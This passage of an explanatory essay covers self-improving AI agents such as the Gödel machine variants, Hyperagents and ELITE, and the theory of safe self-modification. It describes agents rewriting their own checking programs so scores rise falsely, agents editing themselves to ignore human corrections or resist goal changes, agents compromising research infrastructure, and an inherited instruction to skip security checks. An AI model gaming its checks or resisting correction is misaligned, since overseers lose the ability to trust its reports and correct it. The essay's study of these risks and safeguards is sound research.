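|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its entire agent code | The best agent so far |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agent code | Agents with high scores and few children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its agent code | Agents whose descendants do well |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its agent code, after comparing several attempts | Agents whose descendants do well |
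| Hyperagents | Its agent code and its method of finding changes | Agents with high scores and few children |

The Huxley machine chooses which agent to build on by looking at how well each agent's descendants perform, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how much its descendants can improve. If agent A solves 50 percent of its tasks but its descendants average 40, while agent B solves 45 percent and its descendants average 55, the machine favors B. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system given every agent's true potential for producing better descendants could do what a Gödel machine does. In practice, the system has to estimate that potential from a limited number of test results.

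The Mendel machine changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier systems usually showed the agent a single failed attempt. Suppose a failed task used five of the agent's components, one of which was faulty. An agent that picked one of the five at random would have a one in five chance of finding the fault. If the same fault also spoiled another task, and the two tasks shared only two components, the agent could pick between those two and have a one in two chance. The Mendel machine therefore shows an agent its attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

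Liu and colleagues gave their system, the Mendel machine, and the Huxley machine the same starting agent and 200 test attempts each. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 percent and the Mendel machine raised it to 93.2. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 68.3 to 73.3 percent and the Mendel machine raised it to 78.3, a difference of only three tasks between the two machines. Liu and colleagues then tested the agents from the Polyglot runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The Huxley agent scored 13.3 percent and the Mendel agent 26.7, compared with 16.7 for the starting agent.

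Each method probably needs more runs before anyone can say how large the difference is. But the results fit the idea that trial and error works better when each trial starts from a better diagnosis. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the advantage disappeared when comparing attempts did not make the diagnosis more accurate.

Jenny Zhang, who co-led the work on the Darwin machine, then tried to remove its dependence on coding. People had written the machine's procedure for choosing what to change, and had designed it for coding agents. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program that could rewrite both.

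They tested this on two tasks besides coding. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. In the other, it wrote the reward formula for training a simulated four-legged robot to move. The search used a walking task, but in the final test the agent had to write a formula that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores on the final tests, where higher is better.

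| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin machine, as written for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin machine, with instructions people rewrote for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, unable to change how it finds changes | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents' lead over the Darwin machine with rewritten instructions could be due to chance. The experiment does show that the system could itself do the customizing that people had done for the Darwin machine. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it reached 26.7 percent, not far below the Darwin machine's 30.7, although nobody had designed it for coding.

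A further experiment tested more directly whether the system had become better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took the change-making part from finished runs on papers and robots, froze it, and used it to improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the versions from finished runs produced substantial gains, although they had never been used on this subject, while the original version typically produced none. The earlier runs had added general methods to the change-making part, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking which changes had helped.

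This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, since the system improved its ability to improve itself. Its model and tests stayed fixed, as did its way of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

### Keeping changes after reading the code

Testing hundreds of agents takes a lot of computing, and a score doesn't show which of an agent's features to keep. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that decides which features to keep by reading code instead.

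In each round, the current agent's model examines the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular weakness. It builds each one into a separate copy of the current agent, and automatic checks remove any copies that don't run. The model then reads the rest and judges which features complement, duplicate or conflict with each other. It writes a single new version that combines a compatible set. This version replaces the current agent only if it passes a stricter set of checks. None of the checks includes a benchmark task.

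In one round, for example, one version could read a command's complete output, and another could read the exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded. To combine them into a version that did both, the model had to know how each feature worked and how the two would interact in the code that runs commands, but it never had to predict a score.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, starting all three from the same agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley machines used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks for testing during the search. The other two benchmarks were new to every system. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

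| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The Darwin and Huxley machines gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere. Most of their changes must have been specific to those 60 tasks. In a single run, a modified ELITE tested its seven versions on Pro tasks and kept the best one. That version scored 91.7 percent on Pro but lower than the ordinary ELITE on both other benchmarks. The original Darwin machine's changes had carried over better, perhaps because its starting agent was so basic that many obvious, general improvements were still available.

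Reading the code did not remove the need for checks. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7 percent. Two of the five updates that ELITE accepted in one run also made the agent worse, and the system had no way to detect this. Ren and colleagues found it by running the benchmarks afterwards, and benchmark results are also the only evidence that the method works.

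ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, when Claude Opus 5.5 was the model. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7 to 83.3 percent, and the scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points. But the method requires parts that a model can read. It would not help with the weights, because no one could look at two changes to them and judge whether they conflict.

### AI's share of AI research

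The Darwin machine and its successors all leave their models' weights fixed. AI companies change everything, including the training code, the data and the weights of the next model, but people still take part in the process.

Anthropic's Claude models write most of the company's merged code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

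OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. In May, agents' total running time was still less than people's. The figure measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to it. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power available.

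OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided when to scale up, pause or release a model.

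AI agents may be getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. In 129 such moments, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A team that always followed Claude's advice would therefore often have replaced a good decision with a worse one, so the advice is most useful to someone who can already tell that the work is going wrong.

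AI agents have also contributed to an open competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. METR (2026) examined the records and found four, set between late 2025 and early 2026, that were credited to an AI agent together with a person. Particular teams had built all four agents for this kind of research, and METR judged their contributions relatively shallow at the time.

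### Whether the gains compound

AI clearly helps to improve AI, but people disagree about how much. METR (2026) notes that they also use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Some apply the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for feedback that makes progress accelerate or lets it continue without people.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the capability of AI systems, and each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The table shows how long each doubling takes if every doubling of capability also makes research faster by the factor in the left column.

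| Research speeds up by | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

AI contributes to its own improvement in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the top row. In reality, neither number would stay constant for long, since a company might run short of chips or find a much better method.

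Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, argued in 2011 that the difficulty of further progress rises too fast, a problem he called the *complexity brake*. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes it as progress getting harder as science learns more about intelligence. One piece of supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century, but this evidence is weak because patenting also depends on laws and fees.

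The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied the same year that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The human genome can be compressed to about 50 million bytes, and only about half of that concerns the brain, so most of the brain's structure must come from repeating a limited number of patterns. The history of AI since then supports him, because engineers produced capable models with fairly short training programs, without first understanding intelligence or the resulting networks. Allen's brake may slow the understanding of intelligence, but companies found a way to build it that needed much less understanding. The brake could still matter for safety, since Pachocki finds that training results get harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

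Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But he expects *lossy self-improvement*, in which friction uses up so much of each gain that progress looks closer to linear than exponential. He wrote this shortly after Karpathy released autoresearch, and described three kinds of friction.

His first concern is that agents do well at raising a single score, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. The Darwin and Huxley machines' results on SWE-bench Pro are a good example. But Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Another Claude judged those successes, though, and a task can be open-ended without requiring anyone to balance all the goals involved in developing a leading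 model.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. He argues that one researcher can usefully direct three or four, but that few people could think of 300 tasks a day, and that similar agents tend to have similar ideas. ELITE shows the effect of this similarity on a small scale. Its average scores were 70.5, 74.8, 76.1 and 75.6 percent with three, five, seven and nine versions per round. The shortage of tasks may be easier to overcome, because agents at OpenAI already start other agents and give them work.

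He expects that people will still slow the work by deciding who gets computing power, especially when an experiment is expensive. Safety concerns can slow it too. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

Anthropic answers such doubts by arguing that most progress comes from incremental work, which Claude now does well. It says that even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, each person could direct far more work than before, and progress would still compound. It is plausible that people could direct far more work, but it doesn't follow that progress would compound. If choosing directions takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and agents did everything else instantly, research would become 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law, and then stop getting faster.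 For the gains to keep compounding, better models would also have to speed up the remaining 5 percent, or the people doing it would have to get more from each decision.

Measurements so far are inconclusive. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That looks like the top row of the table, but companies were also spending more on computing and researchers. METR points out that finding AI's own contribution would require separating out both of these, and that any acceleration becomes visible only after the new models exist.

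The small self-improving systems are easier to measure but hard to extrapolate from. In one ELITE run, the first accepted update cut the agent's failures on SWE-bench Pro from 40 to 18.3 percent, and the next four together cut them only to 13.3 percent. One might expect returns to diminish this quickly when only the scaffold around a fixed model can improve. A company that also trains a better model every few months keeps giving its agents new room to improve, and the Hyperagents experiments suggest that some of what a system learns about making improvements will carry over.

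Pachocki, who can see OpenAI's unpublished results, has "a strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thinks the systems of the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and will increasingly drive their own development. Outsiders can't check the results he relies on. His company also has a commercial interest in the forecast, although he uses it to argue for extreme caution and slowing down where necessary.

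Pachocki also agrees with the sceptics on some points. He says that current training improves easily measured skills faster than others, which is close to Lambert's first concern. He attributes most progress to growing computing power, and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If that is right, a shortage of chips may soon limit how much agents can speed up research. Pachocki himself expects that progress will also be limited, more and more, by how confident people can be in their ability to monitor the systems.

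## When self-modification needs more than local knowledge

A system is harder to monitor when it can change the parts that evaluate its changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools but not its benchmark, so an edit that damaged a tool would usually lower its score. If a system can also rewrite its benchmark, its score no longer reliably shows whether an edit did damage.

Suppose an agent can solve 80 of the 100 problems in its test. A checking program compares its answers with the correct ones, and the agent keeps any edit to its own code that doesn't lower its score. It rewrites the checking program to make it faster, and by mistake the new version accepts every answer. The score rises to 100, although the agent can still solve only 80 problems. A later edit leaves it able to solve only 60, but the score stays at 100, so the agent keeps that edit too. It has saved its earlier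 versions and would restore one if the score fell, but the score can't fall while the checking program accepts every answer.

When the programmer's new sorting function muddled the invoices, anyone could still spot the error by comparing the new bills with last month's. A fault in the checking program does more harm, because it disables both the check that would have caught it and the rollback that depends on that check. This can happen even if the agent is honest. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents have already raised the scores that decide which changes they keep without getting better at the task.

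An edit can also change an agent's goal. If an agent whose goal is to send correct bills on time drops the word "correct" from that goal, it can meet the new goal more often than it met the old one, so the edit counts as a success when judged by the new goal.

A system can also lose its ability to learn from its mistakes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both success at its task and people's corrections, and that gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. If each edit halved that weight, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits. The agent could still pass every test of its present behavior, because those tests don't measure whether a correction would change that behavior. One remedy the paper proposes is to give the agent a small batch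 of corrections and measure how much its behavior changes. The paper's evidence that competence can hide such a loss comes from a small artificial example, not from AI systems in use.

### Judging an edit by the present goal

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would protect its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this argument precise and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. At every step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses either the goal or the rule for picking actions that it will have at the next step.

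One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. The program that receives the moves has a bug, so the agent could type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose the agent has 100 games left and would win 60 of them with its present goal. With the new goal, it would have no reason to play well and would win 5. The table shows how many points the agent would expect from each choice under three ways of valuing the future.

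| How the agent values its future | Without the edit | With the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it has at the time | 60 | 100 | Make the edit |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 60 | 60 | Either |
| By its present goal, allowing for the change in its play | 60 | 5 | Refuse the edit |

Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to self-modify is harmless for an agent that values the future in the third way and always chooses the best action. Every later version of the agent chooses as well as the original would have, judged by the original goal. The agent can still edit itself, for example to calculate faster, and its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification. An agent that values the future in the second way can damage itself by accident, because it doesn't account for the effect of an edit on its later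 actions.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what those modifications would do. It still holds if the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong, because it compares the agent's choices using those beliefs. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess agent would refuse to change its goal but might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. A billing agent could similarly keep its goal and delete customers' complaints before anyone counted them.

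"Harmless" also means harmless as judged by the original goal. If the designers got that goal wrong and try to correct it, the agent will resist, for the same reason it refuses the command in the chess program. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may edit itself to stop learning, because its present goal gives it no reason to let another goal replace it. The theorem therefore helps most when the designers got the goal right at the start.

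### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real agent always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem under four slight imperfections in the agent: a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, too little concern for the future, and choices slightly worse than the best available.

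With any of the first three, the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst possible loss, and the loss doesn't grow over time. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point per step and values each step 1 percent less than the one before. Its whole future is worth at most 100 points. If the value its goal assigns to each step is off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 2 of those points, however often it edits itself. The agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards, which are almost right, so it never accepts an edit that is harmful by those standards.

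Imperfect choices are more dangerous. Suppose an agent has the right goal and beliefs but sometimes chooses an action worth up to 1 point less than the best one. Because it discounts the future, a point earned 460 steps from now is worth only about 0.01 today. An edit that left it earning no points from that step on would therefore reduce today's value by about 1 point, which is within its margin of error. If each step takes a day, the agent could make that edit today, work well for more than a year, and then fail completely.

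In general, let *ε* be the most that the agent's choice can fall short of the best one, and let *γ* be the value it gives each step relative to the step before. By step *t*, its expected loss compared with its original version can reach

*ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1)

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is everything the agent could earn. Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that comes very close to this limit.

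In a simpler model of decline, an agent loses 1 percent of its remaining ability with each edit. After 100 edits, it has 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of its original ability. The table compares this steady loss with the theorem's worst case for the agent with a margin of 1 point, whose original version would have earned all 100 points.

| Steps | Left if each step costs 1 percent | Left in the theorem's worst case |
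|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 200 | 13% | 93% |
| 300 | 5% | 80% |
| 400 | 2% | 44% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0% |

The steady loss correctly shows that small errors can eventually ruin an agent, but its cause and timing differ from the theorem's. It requires many harmful edits, while in the theorem one edit with delayed effects is enough. It also does most of its damage early, so a test after 100 steps would reveal it but would hardly detect the theorem's worst case. Heavier discounting makes the collapse come sooner. If the agent valued each step 10 percent less than the one before and could again misjudge 1 percent of its total future, it could lose everything after about 44 steps.

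The theorem gives the worst that could happen to an agent that can make any edit at any time, with no people to correct it. It doesn't predict that imperfect agents will behave this way. The reassuring results for the other three imperfections require the agent's errors to be small in every situation, which is much harder to establish than small errors on average. They also require perfect choices, and an agent that combines a slightly wrong goal with slightly imperfect choices can still decline exponentially.

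Discounting causes the problem, and designers often include it only because long-range planning takes too much computing. Someone who cares as much about the agent's five-hundredth step as its first should therefore not rely on how the agent itself values an edit.

### Keeping the ability to learn

An agent can also weaken its ability to learn by making itself more flexible. Suppose it uses the size of an order to predict whether the customer will pay late. A simple rule has one cutoff, such as predicting late payment for every order above $500. A rule with 19 cutoffs divides order sizes into 20 bands and makes a separate prediction for each. If the agent has records of 20 customers whose orders all differ in size, such a rule can match every record, even if coin tosses had decided who counted as late. The match is therefore no evidence that the rule will predict the next customer correctly.

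The *capacity* of a set of models is the largest number of examples the set can match, whatever the right answers are. The rules with up to 19 cutoffs have a capacity of 20. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied what happens when an agent can keep adding to the set in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Ordinary learning theory guarantees that an agent with enough data will find a model almost as good as the best one available to it, wherever the data come from. They proved that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could reach, taken together.

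A series of self-modifications can fail even when each new version passes a local check of its capacity. Suppose every edit installs one fixed rule that cannot adapt to data. Each version then has a capacity of zero. But if the agent can choose its next rule from all possible rules, it can always find one that matches the data it has, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proposed remedy is a *two-gate rule*, which accepts an edit only if the new version passes two tests. The capacity gate requires the new models to belong to a set that people fixed in advance, with a capacity small enough for the amount of data. The validation gate requires the new version to beat the old one on separate data by more than measurement error could explain.

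For example, suppose the separate data are enough to measure the error rate of every permitted model to within 2 percentage points, and the designers want each edit to lower the true error rate by at least 1 point. The new version's measured error rate must then be at least 5 points lower than the old version's. If the old version has a measured error rate of 20 percent, its true rate could be as low as 18. A new version measured at 15 percent has a true rate of at most 17, so it is at least 1 point better even if both measurements are off by the full 2 points.

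The rule also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with a true error rate of 20 percent and the best permitted model has a rate of 5 percent, the agent can accept at most 15 edits. It can use the same validation data for all of them, because the limit on measurement error applies to every permitted model at once. This works only if nobody adjusts the permitted set or the required margin after looking at the data. A smaller margin requires much more data, since halving the measurement error takes about four times as many examples.

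Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that the data come from an unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent that affects its own surroundings. Learning may also still succeed without the guarantee, because large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than would be advisable in theory. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the capacity of everything an agent might become if it can write any program. The two-gate rule is therefore more useful as a warning about repeated edits than as a procedure today's coding agents could follow.

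It also has to stay in force. An agent that wants a higher score might benefit from loosening the gates, so something must protect them, and that protection must itself be protected. The paper suggests making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or subjecting changes to them to the same limit on capacity, but it doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Trusting a successor

An agent might avoid relying on tests if it could prove that its next version is safe. Suppose agent A is deciding whether to switch on a successor, B, that reasons better than A does. A can't predict each of B's decisions, just as a chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger opponent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls the problem of reasoning reliably about such successors *Vingean reflection*. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott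 Garrabrant describe each agent as having all the power in one sense, A because it decides what to build and B because it is much more intelligent.

A may still know how B makes decisions. Suppose B acts only after proving that an action is safe. A could conclude that everything B does will be safe if A could prove that whatever B proves is true. If B uses the same rules of proof as A, this amounts to A proving that its own proofs are always right.

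A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Let *P* be any statement, such as "this action is safe". If A can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then A can already prove *P*. The argument uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself and means "if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true". Once A has proved "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can reason as follows.

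1. If *S* has a proof, A can also prove that *S* has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. *P* follows from *S* together with the fact that *S* has a proof. So if *S* has a proof, *P* has one too.
3. A has already proved that a proof of *P* would make *P* true. So if *S* has a proof, *P* is true.
4. That conclusion is *S* itself, so A has now proved *S*. Since *S* has a proof, *P* is true.

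The argument works for any *P*, so if A could prove that all its proofs were right, it could prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones, and that 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are right. It could prove that a weaker set of rules is reliable and then trust a successor that uses only those rules, but each generation could prove less than the one before.

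*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff met this obstacle in 2013 while studying a chain of agents, each of which had to prove that creating the next one would achieve its goal. The book also makes a more practical objection to relying on proof. A proof about the real world has to start from assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical estimate.

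There are ways around the obstacle, but they restrict what the agent can do or weaken the logic it reasons with. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

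Other researchers have moved from proof to probability. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* calls a set of properties *tiling* if agents that have them will never edit them away, and treats self-trust as the main difficulty. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a theorem that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs never strictly prefer to modify themselves. It finds that if an agent is slightly wrong about its own future choices, the error carries over to the result without growing. That is encouraging, but the error still has to shrink as the agent learns, and the argument doesn't show that it will. According to his MATS project page, *Abram Demski*, he is now modeling human and AI progress as two reasoners with limited computing power and asking when one should trust the other.

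A can still replace its sorting function. It only has to prove that the new function returns the same result as the old one for every list. This is a claim about one piece of code, and A can prove it without proving that its proofs are right in general. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when an edit affects how the next version will reason about later edits.

### How many edits a system must trust

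An online debate about the importance of Löb's theorem was largely about this difference. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, pointed out that people reason fairly reliably about themselves and others without formal proofs. He also argued that an AI could choose successors that are easy to check. Programmers already verify complicated programs by grouping their possible states into a manageable number of categories, and an AI could design its next version to be checked this way.

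One researcher studying self-modification considered a computer copy of a human brain that tried to become far more intelligent through billions of mostly small edits while keeping its original values. The researcher expected the copy to end up with very different values, stop working altogether, or realize that it couldn't be confident enough to make so many edits. To keep the total risk of a billion independent edits at 1 percent, each edit could carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion. The researcher knew of no way to be that confident except formal proof.

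The researcher also thought Steinhardt's method of checking would fail over a long series of AIs, each building the next. The first AI can check the second in detail, but it can't check the millionth, whose design it wouldn't understand. It has to rely on a general argument that safe versions build only safe versions, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to arguments of that kind. Steinhardt believed that some other form of reasoning, closer to how humans reason, would probably be safe enough. He also complained that nobody had given a concrete example of a realistic system that the theorem would stop.

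Another participant asked whether a careful AI would refuse to replace a slow sorting method with a faster one. It would have no reason to refuse, and most of the billion edits might likewise need no general trust. If 999,999,990 of them made ordinary parts faster and ten changed how the system reasons or what it values, a mistake in one of the ten could matter more than mistakes in all the others. Steinhardt's methods suit the edits to ordinary parts. The researcher's concern is mainly about edits to reasoning or values, so it is much weaker if there are few of them.

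Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, doubts that self-modification is a separate problem. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an agent that shares people's values and estimates things as well as people do. Such an agent would estimate the value of creating a successor as it would any other quantity. It would weigh the risks about as well as people would, so people could leave the problem to it.

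Christiano also thinks that "billions" of changes is misleading and that "tens" would be closer. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system almost 14 times as efficient, and by then its earlier design is obsolete. Developers could collect small changes until they add up to a 30 percent improvement, then check them as a package. He estimates that this would slow progress by less than a quarter. With ten packages, the total risk stays at about 1 percent if each package carries a risk of one in a thousand.

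He sees little danger from ordinary bugs, since people would notice them. The dangerous bugs leave a system working almost exactly as intended but change what it is trying to achieve. He expects these to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of the system could also monitor their successors, and designers could make deception hard to hide.

Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made a model malicious on unrelated subjects, is evidence both for and against his argument. It shows that a narrow change can alter a capable system's aims more easily than one might expect. But the change was not hidden, and a few simple questions revealed it. Cutting the number of edits from billions to tens, as he does, doesn't remove the worst case that Tětek and colleagues found, because one edit with delayed effects is enough to cause it.

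The weakest part of his argument is its starting assumption that the agent already shares people's values and judges as well as they do. Such an agent would handle many problems safely, and self-modification may well be one of them. But developers are now letting AI systems edit themselves without knowing whether those systems meet either condition. Until they know, they can't rely on a system to decide which edits to its own judgment are safe.

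### Which parts need an outside check

If the system's checks would still work after a faulty edit, local knowledge and a test of the whole system are usually enough, as they are for the billing program. Otherwise, someone also has to know which safeguards depend on the edited part, and has to judge the edit in a way the edit can't affect.

| Part that changes | Would the system's own checks still work? | What else the change requires |
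|---|---|---|
| Sorting function or search tool | Yes | Nothing beyond the usual tests |
| Records that the evaluator reads | Only for faults that don't affect the records | An independent copy of the records |
| Weights of a model that also judges changes | Not reliably | A judge with different, unchanged weights |
| Test suite or rule for accepting changes | No | A comparison of the old and new tests on the same agent |
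| Goal | No | A judgment by the old goal and by the people responsible |

The row about weights describes the most troublesome case for current AI. In ordinary code, people can keep the checking program in a separate file. A neural network may use many of the same weights to write code and to judge it, so training it to write better code can also change how it judges code. ELITE could rely on its model to read and judge new code partly because the model stayed the same.

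An ordinary part can also belong lower in the table than its name suggests. If the checking program uses the agent's sorting function on answers before comparing them, a fault in that function might make wrong answers look right. A dependency matrix would show this connection, so finding out which safeguards use a part requires knowing how the parts connect, but rarely requires understanding the whole system.

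A fixed outside evaluator keeps scores comparable. If the original checking program had also run on a computer that the agent couldn't alter, it would have given 80 after the first edit and 60 after the second. A fixed evaluator doesn't correct faults that were in the test from the start, and the agent may still learn to do well on that test alone. It also becomes useless once the agent solves all 100 problems. People then have to replace it, and they should keep the agent unchanged while they do. If the same agent scores 80 on the old test and 100 on the new one, the difference must come from the test.

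Stored earlier versions can be used to undo damage that a better test alone would not repair. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system that can rewrite its own method of finding changes. Some test tasks used websites that couldn't prove their identity in the normal way, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip that security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean test. Restoring a version from before the faulty tasks would have removed the instruction, but somebody would first have to notice the problem and work out when it began. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't fix insecure code that customers are already running.

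An earlier version can also review its successor's work, as Christiano suggests. This is most useful while the two have similar abilities, because a much weaker version may not understand what it is reviewing. The system must not be able to edit the stored versions, or a fault could spread to the copies people would use to repair the system.

Limits on scope, such as letting the agent in autoresearch edit only one file, keep the evaluator and the stored versions out of the agent's reach, which makes the other two safeguards dependable. They also shorten reviews, since reviewers know which parts can't have changed. The limits are hard to enforce on a very capable agent. Tětek and colleagues point out that it might exploit bugs or influence its operators, and so gradually gain an almost unlimited ability to modify itself.

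Limits also have a drawback, because a locked part can hold back everything around it. One reader who replied to *seeking collaborators* favored research that accepts this drawback, with "some 'fixed meta level'" in the learning method and enough freedom elsewhere for the AI to become very powerful. If the locked part has to change, people can change it themselves, outside the agent's usual loop. To replace the checking program, they would need to know what it is supposed to measure and which decisions depend on its scores, but not how the agent solves the problems.
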